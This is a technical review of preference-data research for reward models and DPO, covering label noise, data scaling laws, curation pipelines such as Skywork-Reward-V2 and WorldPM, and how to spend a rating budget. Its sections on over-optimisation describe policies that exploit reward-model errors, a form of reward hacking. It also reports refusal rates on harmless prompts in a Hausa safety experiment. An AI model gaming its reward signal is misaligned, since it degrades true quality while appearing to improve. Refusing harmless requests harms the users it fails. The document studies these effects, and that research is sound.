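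The two experiments simulate different raters. Gao and colleagues' rater becomes unsure when two responses are close and at worst chooses at random. Wu reversed all the close pairs, as if the rater could see each small difference and always preferred the worse response. Tired or hurried people probably behave more like the first rater, while a person with a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident answers, may behave more like the second.

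Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because extra data doesn't average them out. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares randomly flipped preference labels in HH-RLHF with flips that depend on length and make shorter responses look better. With length-based flips at rates of 20% and above, a DPO variant designed to withstand random noise performed worse than ordinary DPO.

For months, UltraFeedback's ratings contained a consistent error caused by a scoring bug. According to Wu, correcting the affected ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Collecting more ratings through the same process would not have revealed the bug, which someone found only by reading through the data.

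## When does more preference data help?

More preference data usually helps when the labels are good, though each doubling brings only a small gain, and it may not help at all when the labels are poor. Researchers at Skywork AI added 12 million public preference pairs to a far smaller set, but their reward model did not improve until they filtered the new pairs. A team at Alibaba did gain from 15 million lightly processed pairs, but not on tests of people's subjective preferences.

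### A small gain for each doubling

In OpenAI's early work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size by training seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1%, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 raises accuracy by a little over 3%, and another gain of that size would take 512,000 comparisons. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human rater.

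*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the conversations Anthropic released as HH-RLHF. Preference model accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the dataset or the model grew by the same factor.

The gain from more preference data depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues used four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples to test how well reward models predict further choices from the dataset they were trained on. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where doubling the data added an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, a separate test, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. A reward model trained on more of one group's choices gets better at predicting that group, which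 helps on another test only if high scores on that test depend on the same preferences.

### Over-optimisation

Accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't measure what happens when a policy trains against the reward model. At first, the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses rise together. Then true quality levels off and starts to fall while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the policy has begun to find responses that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues found that after enough training, human judges tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

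Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its scores counted as true quality, and it labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of these, and the team then optimised a policy against each one. In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. True quality then followed

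R = d(α − βd)

where d is the distance between the optimised policy and the starting one. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the responses have changed. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon exploitation of the reward model's errors cancels the gain.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality peaks at 1 when the distance d is 2, and returns to its starting level when d is 4. If a better reward model halves β, quality peaks at 2 when d is 4, so the developer can optimise further before quality starts to fall.

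Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true quality and less over-optimisation, although α and β did not change with the amount of data in any simple way. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through the same data gave no better result than one, while a single pass through four times as much data did much better. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not raise the peak in true quality in these experiments. It had an effect similar to stopping the training early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

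DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality for DPO and related methods, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), fitted these too. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### A law for the amount of data

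Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing link between the amount of data and the height of the peak. They start from a simple picture of the task. Each possible response has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, and a developer uses comparisons to find a good one. The best of m random draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so finding a better response gets harder as m grows. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and it can't identify anything better than the best of those. This gives a ceiling:

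gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Only the smaller of the two terms matters, so more comparisons can't raise the ceiling if the policy must stay too close to its starting point. A developer with ten times the data should let the KL divergence grow by about log 10, or 2.3. Much more than that risks over-optimisation.

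To test the formula, the team used an NVIDIA reward model with 70 billion parameters as the simulated rater. A small model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the team paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons. The team then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each new prompt, each trained model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the simulated rater scored its pick.

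For the smallest reward model, the team fitted four formulas to the highest score reached with each amount of data. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out the last two. The first two, log M and √(log M), are almost impossible to tell apart over this range, though statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise. The choice between them hardly matters for planning. Every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount under log M, while under √(log M), going from 100,000 comparisons to a million adds about 10% less than going from 10,000 to 100,000.

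The team then had the simulated rater make mistakes, more often on close pairs, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve still fitted, though slightly less well (R² of 0.95 to 0.96). In the theory, too, this kind of noise lowers the guaranteed gain but doesn't change how that gain depends on M. More data can therefore still help when a third of the labels are wrong, provided the mistakes are independent.

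Real raters don't meet that condition, because they often overlook the same things. The simulated rater applies one fixed set of preferences, so its judgments about whether a long answer is better than a short one never conflict. If it overrates confident answers, nobody will notice, because it also produces the final scores. The experiments selected among existing responses and did not train a policy, which could have learned to produce more unusual text. Aouad and colleagues leave both human preferences and policy training to future work.

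The dataset grew only by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, with 300 pairs for each. The curve therefore shows the value of more prompts, and it might look different if a developer collected more pairs for the same prompts.

### When exact labels change the rate

In most statistical problems, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n grows, so a hundred times as much data makes an estimate ten times as precise. Better labels usually improve precision by some factor without changing this rate. In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove that noiseless labels can change the rate to about 1/n, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate about a hundred times as precise.

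Suppose someone wants to find the centre of a bell curve and knows that a sample counts as good if it lies within 1 of the centre. A good sample at 3.1 puts the centre between 2.1 and 4.1, and another at 4.9 puts it between 3.9 and 5.9, so together they place it between 3.9 and 4.1. The samples closest to the edge of the good region narrow the range most, and as the number of samples n grows, the distance from the edge to the nearest one shrinks roughly as 1/n.

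One wrong label can remove this advantage. If a rater marks a sample at 5.5 as good, the centre would have to lie above 4.5, and no value would fit all three labels. With noisy labels, the estimator has to weigh conflicting labels instead of ruling values out, and its error again shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

The faster rate also requires that any change in the unknown quantity moves the edge of the good region enough to change some labels, and that the estimator treats the labels as strict constraints. Even with perfect labels, a smooth loss such as the usual logistic loss generally keeps the slower rate and can converge to the wrong answer. Reward models learn with smooth losses, and HelpSteer's raters often disagreed, so the result doesn't imply that slightly cleaner ratings would give NVIDIA faster learning. Its conditions are closer to being met where a program can check whether an answer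 is right.

### Skywork: 40 million pairs, filtered

The largest experiment on curation uses real public data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and models extended those judgements to the rest.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

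1. A language model described each pair's task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. It also wrote a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs with the help of these notes, which they could correct. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have code run to check programs, and they made the final decision themselves.
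3. The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
4. For each human-checked pair, a search found similar pairs in the unchecked pool: eight if the reward model had got the pair wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer. At 60% confidence the number was four, and at 90% it was one.
5. Several language models labelled the new pairs by combined vote. Each saw similar human-checked pairs as examples.

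The second stage involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage checked tens of millions more pairs, and the language models rejudged only those whose existing labels it disagreed with. The team also trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. The team kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this separate model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

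The team tested quantity against quality on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. After they added 12 million uncurated pairs, the reward model did not surpass the initial seed model. When they added curated pairs, the score kept rising, with the largest gain in the second stage, which added the most data.

Random label errors seem unlikely to explain this failure. Curation rejected 14 million of the final 40 million pairs, or 35%. If the early version had a similar share of wrong labels and the errors were random, then by the formula in the previous section, 12 million pairs would be equivalent to 12 million × (1 − 2 × 0.35)², or about 1.1 million clean ones. The seed set held about 80,000 pairs, so adding the equivalent of a million more should have helped. More likely, many of the errors were biased in the same direction, or the new pairs mostly repeated what the model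 had already learned.

Many of the discarded labels were apparently reversed. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and returned them to the training data, the reward model improved at every stage. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, adding swapped pairs raised the average score over seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven tests |
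|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, trained on HelpSteer2 | 70 billion | 93.9 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM, the previous best open model | 70 billion | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with swapped pairs | 8 billion | 97.8 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

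A model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter models on average, so good data can make up for having far fewer parameters. But these models differ in more than their data. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models trained on the same 26 million pairs but scored 6.5 points apart because they started from different language models. Liu and colleagues also report that their dataset produced better reward models than every open dataset they compared it with.

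During a training run on the 16-million-pair version, the 8-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best open model after seeing 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. Selecting those pairs still required the whole process of human checking and repeated retraining.

Smaller experiments in the first round suggest which part of the process mattered. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points. Giving those models similar human-checked pairs as examples added 0.9. Human checking did more, but how people worked made a large difference:

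| Human checking | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With the generated notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With search engines and other tools as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of annotated pairs were different samples, and sampling differences alone produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. This suggests that asking people to check the facts adds a good deal to a decent dataset, while asking them which response looks better adds little.

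### WorldPM: 15 million pairs, hardly filtered

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) took its preference labels from StackExchange votes. It sampled two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen response. This gave 15 million pairs, on which it trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It then measured the models' loss on three kinds of test.

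- **Spotting flawed responses.** Some rejected responses contained a planted error or were well written but off the topic. The loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- **Questions with a right answer.** On mathematics, code and factual questions, larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- **Subjective preferences.** On choices that people or AI judges had made between open-ended responses, more data brought no clear improvement. HelpSteer2 was one of these tests.

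The team suggests that style explains the last result. Length and detail influenced their models less as training went on, but some of the subjective tests give higher scores for both.

Three differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict Skywork's finding that uncurated data doesn't help. First, WorldPM selected its data by source. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and kept only StackExchange, which scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. StackExchange votes also combine the opinions of many readers, often specialists, whereas language models had labelled much of the public data in Skywork's pool.

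Second, Skywork added preference pairs to a seed model that was already good, whereas WorldPM started from language models that had not been trained to judge responses. Noisy data can greatly improve a model that is new to this task without improving one that already does it well.

Third, Skywork reported an average over several benchmarks, which would hide a gain on one kind of test offset by a loss on another. Liu and colleagues think the two results partly agree. Running WorldPM's separate tests on Skywork's models trained on uncurated data would show how far the results agree.

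WorldPM also combines the two kinds of data. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba used their forum-trained model as the starting point for training on human preference sets of 7,000 (apparently HelpSteer2), 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Starting from this model improved results across seven benchmarks, by more than 5% on many parts of them, and the gains were larger when there was less human data. A model can thus learn general skills, such as noticing an irrelevant answer, from millions of rough labels, and then learn what a particular group of users wants from a few thousand careful ones.

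### More data for imitation, less for DPO?

Whether noisy data helps may also depend on the training method. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested this for Hausa in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, each with a harmful prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the translations, and the other 7,000 stayed uncorrected.

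The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the chosen responses from either the corrected examples alone or all 10,000 examples, then applied DPO to each resulting model. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
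| SFT, 3,000 corrected | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, all 10,000 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO, 3,000 corrected | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| DPO, all 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The extra examples clearly helped fine-tuning, even with their translation errors, but changed almost nothing for DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method learns from. Fine-tuning imitates the chosen response, so even a clumsy translation teaches the model some Hausa. DPO learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, but machine translation tends to soften harmful language, so many uncorrected pairs contain two safe responses.

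That explanation is plausible, but the DPO models look so much like the untrained one that the experiment hardly tests it. Their scores nearly match the untrained model's in every column, and some of their sample answers repeat its answers almost word for word. The untrained model and both DPO models answered one Hausa question mostly in Chinese. DPO seems to have undone the fine-tuning, or something may have gone wrong in combining the two steps. In either case, the experiment was unlikely to reveal any benefit from better pairs.

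The fine-tuning result is more reliable, but it shows only that 10,000 mixed-quality examples beat 3,000 good ones. The team did not train on 3,000 uncorrected examples or 10,000 corrected ones, so the effect of the translation errors remains unknown.

### Which errors more data can remove

A simple formula accounts for most of these results. Divide a reward model's error into a part that averages out over many labels and a part that doesn't:

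expected squared error = B² + V/n

The V/n term comes from chance in which pairs are in the dataset and which labels are wrong. The B term would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Suppose that with 10,000 pairs each part contributes 0.04, for a total of 0.08. Ten times the data lowers the total to 0.044, and a hundred times lowers it to 0.0404. Halving B with the original 10,000 pairs lowers it to 0.05, and then collecting ten times the data lowers it to 0.014. More data therefore reduces the total by a larger proportion after B has fallen, which fits Skywork's experience that more data began to help once curation had removed the worst labels.

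Several things can make B large. Raters may share a bias or want something different from what the developer's users want, as StackExchange voters perhaps do. The reward model may be too small to judge the answers, which would explain why WorldPM's small models gained little on questions with a right answer. New data can even raise B if it shifts the model away from its purpose. For example, NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry model scored higher when trained on only the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference than when trained on the whole dataset.

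V/n falls only if the new pairs add new information. Repeated passes through the same comparisons did not help in OpenAI's experiment, and near-copies of existing prompts are unlikely to do much better.

Before paying for more labels, a developer can estimate whether they would help by training on a quarter, half and all of the existing data and scoring each model on the test that matters. If the score is still rising when all the data is used, more of the same data will probably help. If it has stopped rising, the developer should first check the labels, the choice of prompts and the size of the model.

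## How should a fixed rating budget be spent?

A developer with a fixed number of judgements to buy usually learns more from having new pairs rated than from having the same pairs rated again, provided that new pairs cost little to prepare. Which pairs are worth paying to have rated depends partly on the model that will be trained on them. Machine ratings are now so cheap that price is no longer the deciding factor in whether to use them, and the main reason to pay people is that a machine makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

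### More raters or more pairs?

The formula for label noise gives a rough answer. If a judgement is wrong with probability p, a pair carries information in proportion to (1 − 2p)². When p is 0.3, a pair with one rater carries 0.4² = 0.16. If three people judge the pair and the majority decides, the label is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The pair now contributes (1 − 2 × 0.216)² = 0.32, or 0.11 per judgement. If the same three people each judged a different pair, the total would be 0.48, so it is better to use the judgements on new pairs if those pairs are free.

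Suppose instead that preparing a pair costs as much as c judgements. One rater per pair then gives 0.16/(1 + c) per unit of money, and three raters give 0.32/(3 + c), so three raters are better value when c is above about 1.

| Chance that a rater is wrong | Information, one rater | Information, majority of three | Break-even preparation cost, in judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
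| 20% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

Extra opinions are a poor buy when raters are already accurate, because they have few mistakes to correct.

Published prices suggest that c is very small when models write the responses. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of 67 cents for one human preference judgement, and reports that each fine-tuning example its team generated with GPT-4o cost 0.23 cents. At that price, two responses cost less than 1% as much as a judgement. The paper also cites 50 cents to a dollar for a fine-tuning example written by a person. If people have to write something for every pair, c is about 1 and the choice is close.

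A developer can also save money by asking a third person to judge a pair only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority label as always using three judgements but needs an average of 2.42, which lowers the break-even cost to 0.4. HelpSteer2 similarly adds raters only after a wide disagreement. Alternatively, a developer can give a unanimous pair about twice the weight of a split one, which raises the value of three judgements from 0.32 to 0.37.

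### What the calculation leaves out

This calculation treats raters' mistakes as independent. Suppose that 20% of pairs contain a trap that every rater falls for, such as a confident false statement, and that raters are wrong 12.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still wrong 30% of the time, but the majority of three is now wrong on 23.4% of pairs, and the break-even cost rises from 1.0 to 1.6. Buying more pairs doesn't remove the traps either, but giving raters better tools might remove them, as it seems to have done for Skywork's annotators.

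Ambiguous pairs weaken the case for extra raters more. Suppose half the pairs are toss-ups, where neither response is better, and raters are wrong 10% of the time on the other half. The average error is again 30%, but a majority vote can't reduce the error on toss-ups, so the break-even cost rises to 4.1. It falls to 1.4 if the developer gives less weight to pairs on which the votes split. Much of the value of repeated rating therefore comes from identifying which pairs should get less weight.

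In reality, the difficulty of comparing two responses varies continuously. In their work on Bradley-Terry models, Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is right with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the true difference in quality and β is the rater's skill. With β at 1, a rater is right 55% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 88% of the time at a gap of 2. Going from one rater to three raises the information in the pair with the smaller gap from 0.01 to 0.02, and in the pair with the larger gap from 0.58 to 0.85.

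A developer who doesn't know p can estimate it by having two people rate a sample of the pairs. Two independent raters who are each wrong 30% of the time agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, so 58% agreement suggests an error rate of about 30%. This estimate is too low if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Repeated rating matters more for test data than for training data. If 30% of test labels are wrong, a reward model that is 90% accurate appears 66% accurate, and one that is 80% accurate appears 62% accurate. Using the majority label from three raters widens this apparent gap from 4 to 5.7 percentage points. More test pairs would also make a small gap easier to detect, but the extra ratings cost little per use because a test set is small and is reused for every later model.

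### How close the experiments come

Researchers could easily use HelpSteer2 to test directly whether a fixed rating budget is better spent on rating more responses or on collecting more ratings of each one. They could train one reward model on a single rating of every response and another on all three ratings of a third of the responses, so that both models use the same number of ratings.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports related experiments on search systems trained on queries that a language model had matched with relevant passages. For a fixed number of labels, the systems ranked results better when the labels covered all the queries with one passage each than when they covered only half the queries with two each, or a quarter with four. This favours breadth, but each label marked a different passage, so no label was a second check on another.

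*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used simulated raters to vary the number of responses per prompt in test sets while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More responses per prompt made the test better at predicting how a policy would perform when the reward model picked the best of several responses, though the benefit soon faded. There was no clear benefit for policies trained with PPO.

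### Choosing pairs before anyone rates them

To save money on ratings, a developer has to pick promising pairs before anyone has judged them. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) studied this for training in rounds, in which the policy keeps writing new responses. It recommends rating the pairs whose two responses have the closest predicted rewards, and spending more of the budget in the early rounds.

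The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. If P is the chance that raters prefer the better response, the information one comparison gives about the size of the gap is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the responses are equal, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. Raters almost always choose the same response whether the gap is 3 or 6, so their choice hardly helps to distinguish those gaps. The analysis by Sun and colleagues leads to the same advice, because when P is near 1, a small error in the predicted probability becomes a large error in the score.

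Close pairs are also the ones that people get wrong, which is why removing them improved the policy in Google's simulations. The two findings are compatible, because a small *predicted* gap only means that the model scores the two responses about the same. It may still be obvious to a person which is better, for instance when one response contains a false date that the model failed to detect. The most valuable pairs to rate are those that people can judge easily but the model has trouble ranking.

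The 2024 recommendation may need adjusting for human raters. It was based on labels from a model and on the assumption that every pair uses the same amount of the budget, but people probably need longer to judge close pairs.

### Better responses or wider gaps?

For DPO, the quality of the chosen response seems to matter more than anything about the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) took five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%.

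| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9.

Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap within each pair, so the team ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while holding the chosen responses constant added only 0.8 to 1.4. The changes in quality and in the gap differed in size, but quality still had several times the effect per point of reward.

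Pan and colleagues explain this by working out which policy minimises the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

π(y | x) ∝ [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y | x)

Here π_chosen and π_rejected are each response's share of the chosen and the rejected responses. Suppose that β is 1 and that the reference model writes three kinds of response equally often: good, vague and garbled. The chosen responses are 90% good, 5% vague and 5% garbled. If the rejected responses are 20% good, 60% vague and 20% garbled, the trained policy writes good responses 93% of the time. Swapping the vague and garbled shares of the rejected responses leaves that figure at 93%, so it makes no difference which of the two is more common there.

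The rejected responses may add very little. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone gave a score of 35.8, close to the 36.5 from DPO on the best and worst. Choosing carefully between two mediocre responses still gives DPO little worth imitating, so a developer who plans to use DPO may gain more by paying for better responses than for better judgements.

However, rejected responses probably matter more for training a reward model, which has to rank bad responses as well as good ones. The pattern was also much weaker outside AlpacaEval. Moving from low to best chosen responses raised the score on grade-school mathematics by only about one point. On a second set of prompts, from Open Assistant, every combination lowered the model's score for following precise instructions.

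*Balancing the Budget* instead recommends, for most data prices, a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning followed by more spending on preference data. For tasks such as mathematics, where the base model's answers are far from the right style, spending less than 10% of the budget on fine-tuning examples was enough to make the later preference training much more effective.

### A useful pair for one model may harm another

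Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tried to measure the value of individual pairs. A pair's influence is the change in a model's performance on separate validation pairs when the pair is added to its training data. Retraining the model without each pair would take far too long, so the team estimated influence by comparing the direction in which one pair would move the model's parameters with the average direction for the validation pairs. If the directions match, training on the pair should help.

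They computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two small models, split the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued DPO on each third. The lowest third made the models worse on test pairs. The highest third helped at first, but the models then overfitted, greatly widening the margin on some pairs while shrinking it on many others. Only the middle third brought steady improvement. Pairs with very high influence seem to match the quirks of the validation set.

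Even this shortcut took about ten hours for a model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two scores that together took five minutes to compute. The first is the difference in the pair's loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation pairs. The second is how strongly the current model favours the chosen response. Their method keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores.

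The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against each model's fine-tuned starting version. Each selection method kept 64% of the pairs.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selection by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Selection by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Selection by the two quick scores | 87.1 | 71.5 |
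| Only the pairs that the quick scores rejected | 61.2 | 58.3 |

Training on the discarded pairs alone still produced a better model than the starting one. But Llama did worse when trained on all the pairs than on just the selected ones, so adding the discarded pairs apparently did harm.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model. This is supported by the pairs their method selected, which overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Training Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama, and Llama on those selected for Qwen, would be a stronger test. The method's advantage over others that take the model into account was uneven. One of these, RS-DPO, beat the two quick scores for Qwen on AlpacaEval, 74.1 to 71.5.

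Both quick scores require knowing which response raters chose, so the method saves training time but not the cost of collecting the labels it discards.

### Combining open datasets

A developer can also save money by reusing ratings that others have paid for. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with DPO on each of five open datasets, using the same settings, and averaged the results of 14 tests. They then built a mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets.

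| DPO data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

For the first version, the team kept only pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that a separate reward model also preferred and scored fairly high. It also removed duplicates. The resulting dataset barely beat TuluDPO for Llama and led to worse coding and instruction following.

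The filter had been too strict, so the team added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 pairs on factual questions and reasoning, including some with prompts of only average quality. The last 3,000 raised Llama's average score from 55.4 to 56.0. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and all eight models scored higher with it. But the final scores are probably inflated, because the team chose the additions after seeing which tests the first version did badly on.

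HelpSteer's low rank does not show that its ratings are poor. The entry apparently refers to HelpSteer2 and its preferences, which contain only a few per cent as many pairs as TuluDPO. None of the 14 tests has a judge compare open-ended conversational answers, which is the kind of task NVIDIA collected the data for. A language model rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse, often because they lacked context. But real users write such prompts, and a developer who removes them trains the model for neater questions than it will receive.

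### Varied data first, better data later

The best data may also change as training proceeds. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models in two rounds of DPO, using either responses from UltraFeedback or responses the model had written itself. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled every pair, so the standard of judgement stayed the same.

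To separate variety from quality, they also had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer the same prompts. Its responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 8.1.

| Responses in round one | Responses in round two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | – | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 | – | 13.5 |
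| Zephyr's own | – | 13.7 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 23.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 | 29.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Zephyr's own | 33.3 |

In the first round, the varied responses from UltraFeedback helped most. In the second, the better but more uniform responses from Llama 3 helped more than UltraFeedback's, and Zephyr's own responses helped most. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first has to learn what raters like, which requires a wide range of examples, and only then benefits from comparing good responses with slightly better ones.

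Other models did not change in this way. Llama 3 gained more from its own responses from the start, and Phi-2, a weaker model, gained more from UltraFeedback's in both rounds. The team therefore proposes that before each round, PairRM compare the model's own responses with the dataset's, and that the developer train on whichever source wins more often. For these three models, the source that won more often was also the more useful one in eight of nine cases.

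The check's result roughly agrees with Pan and colleagues' advice to train on the best responses available. Zephyr's first round fits that advice less well, because Zephyr gained less from Llama 3's responses than from UltraFeedback's, even though Llama 3's were better. Variety may explain this, but so may other differences. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so the two in a pair probably differ more clearly than two from Llama 3 do.

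Data quality depends only partly on the model being trained. A label that prefers a false answer to a true one is wrong for any model, but how much a model learns from a correctly labelled pair depends on what it can already do. Accurate ratings of varied responses therefore stay useful when a developer moves to a new model, whereas a selection made for the old model may need redoing. Because ratings are expensive and selecting from them costs little, it makes sense to spend the budget on rating a broad pool of responses and to select from that pool again for each model.

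### UltraFeedback: a million ratings from GPT-4

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with GPT-4 in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing more than a million ratings.

To make the scores consistent, the team gave GPT-4 a written definition of each score and had it explain its reasons. They also showed it all four responses to a prompt at once, so that it would judge them by the same standard.

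A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these GPT-4 ratings agreed with human choices in 65.1% of pairs from WebGPT, a dataset it had not seen. The best earlier open model in the comparison reached 62.6%. The GPT-4 ratings were therefore at least as useful for predicting human preferences as the human data available at the time.

Cui and colleagues also compared the average of the four ratings with a single overall score from GPT-4, mixing in the same human datasets each time. The average reached 65.2% on WebGPT, against 62.0% for the overall score, and was at most one point ahead on three other tests. GPT-4 saw four responses together when it rated the attributes, but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores. The advantage may come from that difference rather than from rating attributes separately.

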